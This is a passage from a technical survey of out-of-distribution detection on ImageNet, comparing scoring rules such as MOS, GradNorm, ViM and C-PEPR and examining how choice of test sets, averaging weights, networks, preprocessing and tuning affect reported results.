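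Huang and Li designed MOS (Minimum Others Score) for ID sets with many classes. It is based on the idea that a detector can more easily judge whether an image belongs to a broad group, such as animals, than whether it belongs to any of hundreds of similar classes. Unlike the post-hoc rules, MOS requires some retraining.

The first step is to divide the classes into $K$ groups. Huang and Li use eight broad categories from ImageNet's hierarchy: animal, artifact, geological formation, fungus, natural object, person, plant and miscellaneous. Each group $\mathcal{G}_k$ also gets an extra class, "others". The network then applies a separate softmax within each group:

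$$p_c^k(x) = \frac{e^{f_c^k(x)}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{G}_k} e^{f_{c'}^k(x)}}, \qquad c \in \mathcal{G}_k$$

Here $f_c^k(x)$ is the logit for class $c$ in group $k$, and the sum includes "others". The probabilities add up to 1 within each group instead of across all 1,000 classes.

During training, each image has its true label in its own group and the label "others" in every other group. For example, a photograph of a husky is labeled "husky" in the animal group and "others" in the plant group. The training loss is the sum of the usual classification losses for all eight groups. Each ID image also serves as an outside example for the other seven groups, so the method needs no OOD images for training.

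To classify an image, the network looks for the highest probability of any real class in any group. To detect OOD images, it uses the "others" probabilities:

$$S_{\text{MOS}}(x) = -\min_{1 \le k \le K}\, p^k_{\text{others}}(x)$$

An ID image should have a low "others" probability in its own group, so the minimum is low and the score is close to 0. An image that fits no group should have a high "others" probability in every group, so its score is close to −1.

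Suppose there are only two groups, animals and artifacts. If a husky photograph gets "others" probabilities of 0.05 and 0.98, its score is −0.05. A fern with 0.90 and 0.80 scores −0.80, and a threshold of −0.5 separates the two. An unknown animal may be harder to detect because the animal group learned "others" from teapots and other non-animals. A whale might get an "others" probability of only 0.20 in that group, score −0.20, and pass as ID.

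### The four MOS test sets

Huang and Li paired ImageNet-1k with images from four existing collections. For three of them, they hand-picked classes that are not in ImageNet-1k, then randomly sampled images from those classes.

| Test set | Original collection | Selection | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 859,000 images of over 5,000 plant and animal species | 110 plant classes | 10,000 |
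| SUN | 130,519 images of 397 kinds of scene | 50 nature-related classes, such as forest and iceberg | 10,000 |
| Places | Places365 | 50 classes | 10,000 |
| Textures | 5,640 images of textural patterns | none | 5,640 |

This procedure removes overlapping classes but doesn't screen individual images, so a picture labeled "forest" may still show a bird from an ImageNet-1k class. Textures did not go through the class selection, and it includes a "honeycombed" category although "honeycomb" is an ImageNet-1k class.

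Huang and Li's Places is a different test from the Places365 of Hendrycks and colleagues because it uses only 50 chosen classes, while Places365 includes barns and volcanoes. In the 2019 experiment, KL Matching had a higher AUROC than MSP on Places365 (79.4% to 77.3%), but it was slightly behind on Huang and Li's selection (76.49% to 76.76%). The studies also used different networks, so the change of images may not be the only cause of the reversal. A table that merged the two datasets under "Places" would hide the differences in both images and networks.

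None of the chosen classes are animals, although about 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes are. The four sets therefore do little to test cases where an unknown animal fits the animal group too well.

### What MOS achieved

For the main comparison, Huang and Li used BiT-S-R101x1, a ResNetv2-101 trained on ImageNet-1k. They retrained only its last layer, once with the grouped softmax for MOS and once with an ordinary softmax for the other rules. Classification accuracy was almost the same, at 75.16% and 75.20%, so MOS improved detection without noticeably worsening classification. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

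| Scoring rule | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 63.69 | 79.98 | 81.44 | 82.73 | 76.96 |
| ODIN | 62.69 | 71.67 | 76.27 | 81.31 | 72.99 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.34 | 88.43 | 89.75 | 52.23 | 81.69 |
| Energy | 64.91 | 65.33 | 73.02 | 80.87 | 71.03 |
| KL Matching | 27.36 | 67.52 | 72.61 | 49.70 | 54.30 |
| MOS | 9.28 | 40.63 | 49.54 | 60.43 | 39.97 |

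MOS has the best average by more than 14 points, but it is only third on Textures, behind KL Matching and Mahalanobis. Mahalanobis is second on Textures but worst on the other three sets. KL Matching's good average comes from iNaturalist and Textures, where it is far ahead of Energy. It is about level with Energy on Places and slightly behind on SUN.

MOS was also fast. It processed the test images in 3.2 minutes, compared with 20.6 for KL Matching.

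Huang and Li then tested how much the choice of groups matters. When they formed eight groups by clustering the network's features instead of using ImageNet's hierarchy, MOS still beat MSP by an average of 18.2 points in FPR95. Even with random groups, MOS beat MSP on three of the four test sets, though classification accuracy fell by 0.98 points. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from training with an "others" class rather than from grouping similar classes.

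### GradNorm and ReAct reuse the test sets

Huang and Li published their code, data and list of chosen classes so other researchers could test on the same images. Li's own group was the first to do so, using the four sets and the same type of network to test GradNorm, a post-hoc rule, in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021).

GradNorm takes the KL divergence between a uniform distribution over the classes and the network's softmax output. It then computes the gradient, which records how much this divergence would change with each weight in the last layer. The score is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. With the features $h(x)$ that enter the last layer, this works out as a product of two sums:

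$$S_{\text{GradNorm}}(x) = \Big(\sum_m |h_m(x)|\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{C} \big|\,p(y=i \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{C}\,\big|\Big)$$

The first factor measures the size of the features. The second measures how far the probabilities are from uniform, and ranges from 0 when all classes are equally likely to almost 2 when one of 1,000 classes has all the probability. In the earlier example with three classes, the second factor is 0.80 for the husky and 1.28 for the whale, so on its own it wrongly ranks the whale higher, as MSP does. GradNorm ranks the husky higher only if the husky's features are more than about 1.6 times as large. The method therefore relies on ID images producing larger features.

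GradNorm's average FPR95 was 54.70%, far better than Energy's 71.03% and close to the 54.30% that Huang and Li had measured for KL Matching. MOS still performed much better, but GradNorm works without retraining. These results can be compared across papers because the test images and the network were the same.

*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) tested its method of capping large feature values on the same four sets of images, but with a different network, mainly a ResNet-50. Its average FPR95 was 31.43%, compared with 39.97% for MOS. Part of this apparent lead may come from the ResNet-50, because Energy also did better on this network, at 58.41% instead of 71.03%.

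The papers that introduced KNN and ASH also used the four sets, and Rakotoarivony still used them in 2025. By then, "the ImageNet benchmark" often meant ImageNet-1k with those sets.

### ViM and OpenImage-O

In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) kept ImageNet-1k as the ID set but replaced most of the OOD images. They built OpenImage-O from the test set of OpenImages, which contains Flickr photographs collected without a fixed list of classes. OpenImage-O therefore has a more natural mix of subjects than datasets limited to 110 plant classes or 50 kinds of scene.

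They also removed overlap image by image. To avoid checking every photograph against 1,000 classes, annotators compared it with the ten classes that a classifier ranked most likely. At least two people examined each photograph and kept it only if they agreed that it was OOD. The final set has 17,632 images, almost nine times as many as ImageNet-O.

Their full test combines OpenImage-O, ImageNet-O, Huang and Li's iNaturalist images and Textures, but not SUN or Places. They dropped four Textures categories that overlap with ImageNet-1k, including "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed", which left 5,160 images. Their ImageNet-O test uses all 1,000 ID classes instead of the original 200.

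Their scoring rule, ViM, combines logits and features. It first finds the main directions in which the features of training images vary. For a new image, it measures the length $r(x)$ of the part of the feature vector that lies outside those directions. It then treats $\alpha\, r(x)$ as the logit of an additional class for unknown images, where the constant $\alpha$ brings these values to the same scale as the largest ordinary logits. The softmax probability of the additional class is

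$$p_{\text{unknown}}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha r(x)}}{e^{\alpha r(x)} + \sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{f_i(x)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,S_{\text{Energy}}(x) - \alpha r(x)}}$$

Here Energy has $T = 1$. The second form shows that ranking images by this probability is the same as ranking them by Energy minus a penalty for unusual features. ViM can therefore reject an image with large logits if its features differ enough from those of the training images.

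With BiT-S, ViM reached an average AUROC of 90.91%. MOS had reached 90.11% with the same kind of network on Huang and Li's sets. The 0.8-point difference is weak evidence of which method is better, because only the iNaturalist images are identical in both tests.

### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, introduced the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) to measure how models respond to new classes rather than new kinds of picture. SSB therefore takes its OOD images for ImageNet-1k from ImageNet classes outside ImageNet-1k. It has the same advantage as the split by Roady and colleagues, but it keeps all 1,000 classes as ID, so researchers can use published classifiers.

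Vaze and colleagues chose their OOD classes from the ImageNet-21K-P classes that are not in ImageNet-1k. For each candidate, they counted the steps in the WordNet hierarchy to each ImageNet-1k class and added up these distances. The 1,000 candidates with the smallest totals, which are the closest in meaning to the ImageNet-1k classes, form the hard set, and the 1,000 with the largest totals form the easy set. Because the procedure relies on class labels, a narrower version of an ImageNet-1k class may count as OOD.

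Their main finding was that networks that classify the known classes more accurately also tend to detect unknown ones better. This is another reason not to compare detectors that use different networks.

Zhang and colleagues later drew on several of these collections for OpenOOD v1.5. Its near-OOD images come from a 980-class version of SSB's hard set and from NINCO, a set that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked by hand. Its far-OOD images come from iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

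The following table shows which images each study used. Most of these studies can be described as testing on ImageNet, but their tests were rarely the same.

| Study | ID classes | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Other OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roady and colleagues | 500 of ImageNet-1k | – | – | Places-434 without 18 shared classes | – | the other 500 classes; noise |
| *Natural Adversarial Examples* | 200 of ImageNet-1k | – | – | – | – | ImageNet-O |
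| *A Benchmark for Anomaly Segmentation* | ImageNet-1k | – | – | Places365, no selection described | yes | LSUN; noise; blobs |
| *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection*, main experiment | ImageNet-21K-P | – | – | – | – | Species |
| MOS, GradNorm, ReAct | ImageNet-1k | 110 plant classes | 50 classes | 50 classes | all 5,640 images | – |
| ViM | ImageNet-1k | the same 110 classes | – | – | 5,160 images | OpenImage-O; ImageNet-O |
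| SSB | ImageNet-1k | – | – | – | – | 2,000 classes of ImageNet-21K-P |
| OpenOOD v1.5 | ImageNet-1k | yes | – | – | yes | OpenImage-O; SSB-hard; NINCO |

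## How much do results depend on which out-of-distribution images are chosen?

The choice of OOD images alone can change which detector performs best. The clearest case comes from *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which gives separate results for 14 OOD sets. Four are the MOS test sets, and the other ten are the groups of organisms in Species, with up to 12,800 images from each. Every method uses ImageNet-1k as the ID set and the same frozen backbone, BiT-S-R101x1, and each figure is the mean of ten runs.

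### PEPR and its results on 14 sets

The paper introduces a method of its own, PEPR (predicted embedding power regression). Like KL Matching, PEPR relies on known images producing familiar patterns of class probabilities, but it stores no templates. A few extra layers between the backbone and the classifier turn each image into a vector $z$ of 256 numbers, scaled so that each number averages about zero over the training data. A second small network, the regressor $R$, learns to predict $z$ from the class probabilities $\hat{y}$ alone. For a familiar pattern of probabilities it should predict a few large positive numbers, and for an unfamiliar one it should predict values near zero. The score is the mean square of the positive predictions:

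$$S_{\text{PEPR}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\, R(\hat{y})_i\big)^2$$

The combined form, C-PEPR, adds 0.01 times the mean square of $z$ itself. Both forms use the grouped softmax from MOS. With an ordinary softmax, average AUROC dropped from 84.2% to 78.4%.

The table gives AUROC in percent for C-PEPR, MOS and KL Matching.

| OOD set | C-PEPR | MOS | KL Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
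| iNaturalist | 94.8 | 97.5 | 89.9 |
| SUN | 87.9 | 92.5 | 81.5 |
| Places | 85.9 | 89.7 | 78.4 |
| Textures | 56.0 | 78.7 | 83.2 |
| Species: amphibians | 72.2 | 59.1 | 72.1 |
| Species: arachnids | 82.0 | 67.5 | 69.5 |
| Species: fish | 84.1 | 72.9 | 79.5 |
| Species: fungi | 96.7 | 93.1 | 73.4 |
| Species: insects | 82.4 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| Species: mammals | 76.1 | 66.9 | 75.4 |
| Species: microorganisms | 86.4 | 93.5 | 89.0 |
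| Species: mollusks | 82.5 | 75.7 | 69.8 |
| Species: plants | 95.7 | 98.0 | 91.5 |
| Species: protozoa | 96.1 | 95.7 | 83.7 |

C-PEPR beats MOS on eight out-of-distribution sets and loses on six, so which method has the better average depends on which sets are included and how many times each is counted.

| Sets in the average | C-PEPR | MOS | KL Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four MOS test sets | 81.2 | **89.6** | 83.3 |
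| Those four plus amphibians, fish and mammals | 79.6 | 79.6 | **80.0** |
| All 14 | **84.2** | 82.4 | 78.9 |
| The four plus Species counted as one set | 82.0 | **87.6** | 82.0 |

The last row is calculated from the published results for each set, as are KL Matching's average in the first row and C-PEPR's in the second. The paper reports the other averages.

On the four MOS test sets, MOS leads C-PEPR by more than eight points. Someone who read only papers using those sets would have no reason to consider C-PEPR. Textures accounts for about two-thirds of the gap, because C-PEPR scores only slightly above chance there. The paper suggests this may be because $z$ is a poor signal on Textures, where a detector using only the mean square of $z$ scores 50.0%. But that detector scores only 54.1% on microorganisms, where C-PEPR reaches 86.4%, so the explanation is incomplete.

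Adding amphibians, fish and mammals puts KL Matching ahead of MOS, though by only 0.4 points. These three groups were picked after the fact to make the point, but a researcher could easily have chosen them in good faith. MOS does badly on all six animal groups in Species, averaging 69.2% against 79.9% for C-PEPR. MOS's own test sets have no animal classes, so they could not have revealed this. Some of the gap may come from flaws in the test, since Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet-1k objects in many Species images, and a detector is right to accept those images.

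C-PEPR leads on the full set of 14, but only because each Species group counts as much as the whole of SUN or Places. Averaging the ten groups first, so that Species counts once, puts MOS back ahead by more than five points. C-PEPR has the higher average whenever the Species groups together carry more than about 59% of the weight. They carry 71% when all 14 sets are weighted equally, and 20% when Species is one of five equal sets.

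*Predicted Embedding Power Regression* counts the groups separately, following the study that introduced Species, and notes that this gives the collection more influence.

Its claim of a statistically significant improvement concerns variation between runs. Over the ten runs, the 14-set average had a standard deviation of 0.9 points for C-PEPR and 0.1 for MOS, so the lead of 1.8 points would probably hold after retraining if the test sets stayed the same. It is little evidence of a lead on other OOD images, because the difference between the two methods ranges from 22.7 points in favour of MOS on Textures to 14.5 in favour of C-PEPR on arachnids, with a standard deviation across sets of about 10.

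The choice of metric matters too. MOS has a better average FPR95 than C-PEPR over all 14 sets (52.5% against 56.9%). It is also better on the four MOS sets (38.8% against 43.4%) and the ten Species groups (58.0% against 62.2%), so it would stay ahead however these two averages were weighted. The paper's case for AUROC is that 95% is an arbitrary threshold, but a user who has to accept 95% of known images would still do better with MOS on most of these sets.

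### Why no average is neutral

An average over test sets looks like a summary without assumptions, but it corresponds to a definite mixture of unknown images. Suppose a share $w_k$ of the OOD images that a system meets comes from the kind of images in set $k$. Because AUROC is a probability over random pairs of ID and OOD images, its value for the mixture is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{mix}} = \sum_k w_k\, \text{AUROC}_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

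The same holds for FPR95, because its threshold depends only on the ID images. A plain average over 14 sets is therefore the exact AUROC for a mixture of OOD images in which mollusks, fungi and SUN's nature scenes are equally common. If Species counts as one set, the average instead assumes that Textures images are as common as images from all the Species groups together. Neither mixture is a sensible forecast of what most applications will encounter. Pooling all the images and computing a single AUROC also imposes a weighting, because each set then counts in proportion to its number of images.

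Someone who knows the application can choose better weights. Most unknown images from a wildlife camera will show unfamiliar animals, which favours C-PEPR over MOS, while an app for sorting holiday photographs will receive more scenes. Without such knowledge, there is no population of unknown images to sample from. Bitterwolf and colleagues make this point about NINCO, their hand-checked set of 64 OOD classes. They could not draw classes at random from everything a classifier might encounter, so they aimed for variety and difficulty. The mean over the 64 classes is a convenient overview, but it gives 11% of the weight to the seven classes from a collection of food photographs.

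In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) found that detectors' measured performance also depended on how classes were divided into ID and OOD. They built different benchmarks from ImageNet and Places365 by varying how they assigned each class to one side or the other, based on its similarity in meaning to the training classes.

If one detector is better than another on every test set, weighting the sets differently doesn't change which ranks higher. In the ResNet-50 results of Zhang and colleagues for ImageNet-1k, ASH has the highest AUROC of all the post-hoc rules on both near-OOD and far-OOD images, so it would rank first under any weighting of those two averages. ViM has a higher AUROC than MSP on far-OOD images (92.68% vs. 85.23%) but a lower one on near-OOD images (72.08% vs. 76.02%), so their order depends on the weighting.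 Across all the methods, those that score higher on near-OOD images also tend to score higher on far-OOD images. Reversals are most likely between detectors that use different signals.

### How a scoring rule can win on one set and fail on another

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared MSP, ODIN, Mahalanobis and their own method, POD, on 16 pairs of ID and OOD sets, all of small images. POD measures the distance to a sample of images from each known class. The ID sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), and every detector used a ResNet-34. Without OOD images for tuning, no method beat another on all 16 pairs.

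That is a demanding standard, and the ranking was fairly consistent across pairs. ODIN and Mahalanobis each beat MSP on 14 of the 16 pairs, and Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 12. The ranking changed more when Tajwar and colleagues trained on only 10% of the ID images. Mahalanobis then beat ODIN on only three pairs, probably because it has to estimate a large covariance matrix from the training images. When both methods could be tuned on OOD images, Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 11 pairs with the full training data and six with the reduced data.

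Both the known and the unknown images differ across the 16 pairs, so the pairs don't isolate the effect of the choice of OOD images. Two artificial examples explain that effect better. Each consists of points in a plane, with two known classes that a straight line separates perfectly.

In one example, the OOD points lie far from the dividing line and from all known points. A linear classifier's confidence rises with distance from the line, so MSP gives every OOD point a higher score than any known point, and its AUROC is 0%. A rule that measures the distance to the nearest training point gets 100%. In the other example, the OOD points lie close to the line, where the classifier's confidence is low, and a few stray training points lie near them. Here MSP gets 100% and the distance rule gets 32.5%.

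MSP detects images that fall between known classes, and distance rules detect images that are far from the training data. An OOD image may have either property without the other, so even careful implementation would not make one rule best everywhere. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that OOD detection as usually defined is too broad a problem, and they suggest narrower settings in which rankings might stay stable. Narrowing the setting means deciding in advance how much each kind of OOD image counts. For example, a benchmark could test only on unfamiliar species similar to the known ones, but its results would then apply only to that kind of unknown.

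### Reporting more than an average

Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing results for every OOD class, along with a plot of how the results are distributed over the classes. Readers can then apply their own weights to the classes. For a vision transformer, MaxLogit has a clearly better mean FPR95 than MSP, but their plot shows that the improvement comes from the easier classes and that MaxLogit is no better on the hardest ones. Mahalanobis improves on MSP for both easy and hard classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues regard an improvement on most classes as stronger evidence than a better mean, because a method may have been fitted too closely to a few test sets.

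Per-class results are less precise than results on the whole dataset. NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 classes, or about 92 per class. If a detector accepts half the images in a class, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so small differences on individual classes mean little. It is also often hard to choose a detector from 64 separate results.

Results on the worst classes reveal failures that matter even when they are rare. The detector with the best mean on NINCO combined Mahalanobis with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k. It accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which networks often mistake for the ImageNet-1k class "sea lion", and 84% of the donuts, mostly as bagels. Fur seals can be distinguished, since a classifier trained on ImageNet-21k, which has a class for them, recognised them in 92% of the images. But a ranking by worst class would depend heavily on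 whether the dataset happened to include fur seals, and adding classes can lower a detector's worst result but never raise it.

Pass-or-fail tests suit inputs that any detector should reject. Bitterwolf and colleagues provide 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, such as plain black or white frames, with 400 images of each kind. They suggest that a detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images of that kind. Black frames could come from a broken or covered camera, so accepting all of them would be a serious fault, even if averaging that result with those for 64 other classes barely changed the mean.

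Some detectors that do well on photographs failed these tests. With ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, trained only on ImageNet-1k, both ViM and Mahalanobis accepted every black, white and grey image, while MSP accepted none. On the pretrained vision transformer, ViM rejected all the black images and accepted all the white ones. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed more than one test on at least 21 of the 26 networks. The 10% limit is a convention that users can change, and the number of failures doesn't distinguish a detector that accepts 11% of a test's images from one that accepts all of them. Passing also doesn't show that a detector will reject photographs of classes outside ImageNet-1k, such as fur seals, so Bitterwolf and colleagues report these results separately from the NINCO mean.

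More test sets would cover more kinds of out-of-distribution images, but good ones take a lot of work to build. For NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected every image themselves, with a classifier's five most likely ImageNet-1k labels shown as a reminder, and consulted dictionary definitions and species taxonomies when in doubt. Adding sets also doesn't solve the weighting problem. C-PEPR overtook MOS when the number of sets rose from four to 14, largely because all ten new sets came from one collection.

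### Difficulty levels tailored to each classifier

A different approach is to grade the unknown images by difficulty. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, argue that difficulty depends on the detector. For example, ImageNet-O consists of images that a ResNet-50 confidently mislabelled, and every other network they tested did better on it than ResNet-50.

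They therefore build a separate test for each combination of a classifier and a scoring rule. The OOD images come from ImageNet-21k, after they remove the ImageNet-1k classes, broader and narrower versions of those classes, and classes that usually appear in the same picture as a known one, such as "pool table" with "pool ball". The procedure then has four steps:

1. Take 200 images from each remaining OOD class and set aside 50 of them for testing.
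2. Average the detector's scores on the other 150. For a class $\bar{y}$ with estimation images $c_{\bar{y}}$, this gives the severity score
$$s(\bar{y}) = \frac{1}{|c_{\bar{y}}|}\sum_{x \in c_{\bar{y}}} S(x)$$
A high value means the detector tends to take the class for a known one.
3. Sort the classes by severity and form every group of 1,000 neighbouring classes in that order.
4. Choose 11 groups at equal intervals, from level 0, the easiest, to level 10, the hardest. The detector's AUROC on the test images of each group is its result for that level.

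Level 5 is therefore a typical group for that detector. A user who can tolerate many errors, such as the maker of an entertainment app, might look mainly at this level, while a medical user might care more about level 10.

Galil and colleagues applied the procedure to 525 published ImageNet-1k classifiers with MSP as the scoring rule. Most OOD classes appeared at each of the 11 levels for at least one classifier, which supports their view that difficulty depends mostly on the network. There were exceptions, such as viceroy butterflies, which look so much like monarchs, an ImageNet-1k class, that every classifier labelled more than half of them as monarchs.

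The overall ranking of the classifiers was fairly stable between levels 0 and 5, with a Spearman correlation of 0.846 (1 means identical rankings, and values around 0 mean unrelated ones). The large vision transformer ViT-L/32-384 came first at every level. Galil and colleagues conclude that a few levels usually suffice for choosing a model. This seems right for the lower and middle levels, but the correlation between levels 0 and 10 was only 0.376, so rankings on easy unknowns are a poor guide to rankings on the hardest ones.

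Zhang and colleagues, who built OpenOOD v1.5 around fixed test sets, object that the procedure tests different detectors on different images. Level 10 for MSP and level 10 for ASH contain different classes, so comparing the two detectors at that level is ambiguous. The procedure also requires running each detector on nearly all of ImageNet-21k, which takes a lot of computation for large networks or slow scoring rules.

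The first objection affects how to read one of the framework's own findings. Replacing MSP with ODIN on ViT-L/32-384 improved AUROC by 0.4% at level 0 and by 9% at level 10. Galil and colleagues regrouped the classes for each scoring rule, because groups that are hard for MSP might give ODIN an unfair advantage. The 9% therefore compares ODIN on ODIN's hardest classes with MSP on MSP's hardest classes, and doesn't measure how much ODIN would help on any one set of images.

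Galil and colleagues anticipated the problem and offer a proof that such comparisons are valid at level 10. Let $Z$ be the hardest group for detector A and $K$ the hardest for detector B, and suppose A does better on $Z$ than B does on $K$. Since $Z$ is the hardest group for A, A must do at least as well on $K$. Combining the two gives

$$\text{AUROC}(A,K) \ge \text{AUROC}(A,Z) > \text{AUROC}(B,K)$$

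so A beats B on the same images, those in $K$. They add that a mirror-image argument works for level 0.

The proof covers only B's hardest group, so B could still beat A on $Z$. It also assumes that the group with the highest average score has the lowest AUROC, which need not be true. Suppose all ID images score 0.8. An OOD class whose images all score 0.7 is perfectly separable. A class with half its images at 1.0 and half at 0.3 has a lower average, 0.65, but an AUROC of only 50%.

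The top levels may also contain mislabelled images. The filter removes classes by name, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the remaining set still includes "orange tree", although "orange" is an ImageNet-1k class. A classifier that confidently recognises the fruit raises the severity score of "orange tree" and moves the class towards level 10, where accepting it counts as an error. The tailored levels are therefore most useful for finding which unknowns a given detector confuses with known classes. Choosing between two detectors still requires running both on the same images.

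## What besides the images must be the same for a fair comparison?

A published result such as "an FPR95 of 40%" depends on the scoring rule, the trained network, the ID and OOD images, how those images are resized and cropped, how the rule's settings are chosen, and the metric. A difference between two results shows that one scoring rule is better only if everything else on that list was the same and the difference is too large to be due to chance.

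Even then, the conclusion holds only for the conditions of the experiment. A rule that wins on one network can lose on another.

### The network and its training

Networks with the same architecture can differ in how they were trained. Zhang and colleagues tested ResNet-50 classifiers trained with different data augmentation, which alters training photographs to make them more varied. AugMix blends each photograph with altered copies of itself, and PixMix mixes it with a second image. The table gives AUROC on their near-OOD images, in percent.

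| Training of the ResNet-50 | MSP | ReAct | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.02 | 77.38 | 78.17 |
| AugMix | 77.49 | 79.94 | 82.16 |
| PixMix | 76.86 | 79.12 | 78.92 |

Training with AugMix raised ASH's score by 3.99 points, more than the gap between the best and tenth-best post-hoc rules on the ordinary network. With PixMix, ReAct moved slightly ahead of ASH. Comparing ASH on the AugMix network with MSP on the ordinary one would give ASH a lead of 6.14 points, but its lead is 2.15 points when both use the ordinary network and 4.67 when both use the AugMix network.

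Changing the architecture has a larger effect. ASH and ReAct are the two best post-hoc rules on the ordinary ResNet-50, but both did much worse when Zhang and colleagues tested them on two transformers, ViT-B-16 and Swin-T. Relative Mahalanobis did much better on the transformers than on the ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues suspect the results differ because most post-hoc rules were designed with convolutional networks in mind. The transformers also classified ID images more accurately (about 81% against 76%) without being clearly better at detection, so a more accurate architecture does not guarantee better detection.

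Rozumnyi and colleagues also found, using newer rules, that the best rule depends on the model. On their test set of 655 OOD images from the ImageNet-1k validation set, the lowest FPR95 came from normalised relative Mahalanobis with a ResNet-50, NAC with SwinV2-B, and ViM with DINOv2.

### One rule, two results

Results for the same method can differ widely between experiments that look the same. Huang and Li tested KL Matching with the BiT-S-R101x1 backbone on the four MOS test sets, and *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* later did the same. Huang and Li report an FPR95 of 27.36% on iNaturalist, while the later paper reports 45.6%.

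| OOD set | FPR95, Huang and Li | FPR95, *Predicted Embedding Power Regression* | AUROC, Huang and Li | AUROC, *Predicted Embedding Power Regression* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 27.36 | 45.6 | 93.00 | 89.9 |
| SUN | 67.52 | 71.5 | 78.72 | 81.5 |
| Places | 72.61 | 76.8 | 76.49 | 78.4 |
| Textures | 49.70 | 62.4 | 87.07 | 83.2 |
| Average | 54.30 | 64.1 | 83.82 | 83.3 |

KL Matching's FPR95 is worse in the later paper on every set, by about ten points on average, while its average AUROC is almost the same. On iNaturalist, the two papers' FPR95 differs by only 1.8 points for MSP and 1.9 for MOS, so the cause is probably something that affects KL Matching in particular.

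A fair comparison may require using the same images to build the templates, which are the average class probabilities that the rule compares each new image with. *Predicted Embedding Power Regression* builds them from training images and advises against using the ID test images, because with only one test image per class, each template would be that image's own output and every ID image would match perfectly.

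With more images per class the effect is weaker but does not disappear. If a template $d_k$ is the average of $n$ outputs and one of them is the output $p$ of the image being scored, then every entry of $d_k$ is at least $p_y/n$. This limits the divergence:

$$\text{KL}[p \,\|\, d_k] = \sum_y p_y \log \frac{p_y}{d_{k,y}} \le \sum_y p_y \log n = \log n$$

ImageNet-1k has 50 validation images per class, and $\log 50 \approx 3.9$. If the templates were made from these images, no ID test image could score much below −3.9, while an OOD image could score far lower. This limit would mostly help the lowest-scoring ID images, which set the FPR95 threshold, so it would improve FPR95 more than AUROC. The results in the table fit this explanation, provided that Huang and Li's templates included the ID test images.

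Templates made from training images could also produce a gap on their own. A network's predictions are usually more confident on images it has trained on, so these templates may be sharper than its typical output for a new ID image. New ID images with less confident predictions would then match the templates poorly.

The other possible cause is the last layer, which both papers retrained. Huang and Li used stochastic gradient descent for 20,000 steps, while *Predicted Embedding Power Regression* used Adam for 10,000 steps on stored backbone outputs. The resulting classifiers were not equivalent, since the MOS version was 75.16% accurate in the first paper and about 77.4% accurate in the second. KL Matching uses all the probabilities, so a change in how the last layer spreads them could affect it more than MSP, which uses only the largest. Testing both kinds of template on one network would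 show how much of the gap each cause explains.

### Image preparation

Networks need images of a fixed size, and researchers resize and crop images differently. Many published ResNet-50 classifiers take images of 224 by 224 pixels, less than a quarter as many pixels as Huang and Li used. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced *OpenOOD*, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues extended, and they list such differences among the obstacles to fair comparison.

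The ID and OOD images should also be resized with the same program. Otherwise, a detector may tell them apart by the traces that resizing leaves, as with the artefacts in LSUN-R and TIN-R.

Scores depend on how a picture looks as well as on what it shows. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes to the ID test set, MSP's near-OOD AUROC fell from 76.02% to 60.79%. This drop is a reason to keep preprocessing the same, but it doesn't measure the effect of ordinary preprocessing, because most of these changes are far larger than a different crop.

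### Tuning on the test images

Many scoring rules have settings to choose, such as ReAct's cap on feature values or the number of neighbours in KNN. Choosing the settings that work best on the OOD test images inflates the result, because nobody deploying a detector has the unknown images in advance. Zhang and colleagues cite the papers that introduced ODIN and Mahalanobis as examples of this practice.

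Part of the advantage of choosing settings on the test images is luck. Suppose ten settings are equally good, and each measured FPR95 has a random error of about 2 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten would look about 3 points better than it is. The true bias would be smaller, because all ten settings are tested on the same images and their errors are largely the same. A larger test set reduces this part of the advantage but not the rest, which comes from fitting the settings to one kind of OOD image.

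Rozumnyi and colleagues measured an extreme case of such advance knowledge. They used vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. The NegLabel method adds names from outside the ID classes and flags images that match those names better than the ID class names. FPR95 averaged 58.6% over eight models when a language model generated the added names from the ID classes, and 13.8% when the added names were the correct names of the objects in the test set. Rozumnyi and colleagues present 13.8% as a limit on what better names could achieve, not as the performance of a usable detector.

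In a milder case from the same study, Rozumnyi and colleagues tested a version of NegLabel that takes its additional names from WordNet. They used 5,000 names instead of the usual 10,000 because that worked better for seven of the eight models on their own test set, which makes the WordNet result (74.6%) slightly too good. Their conclusion that generated names work better still holds, because the tuning favoured the WordNet names.

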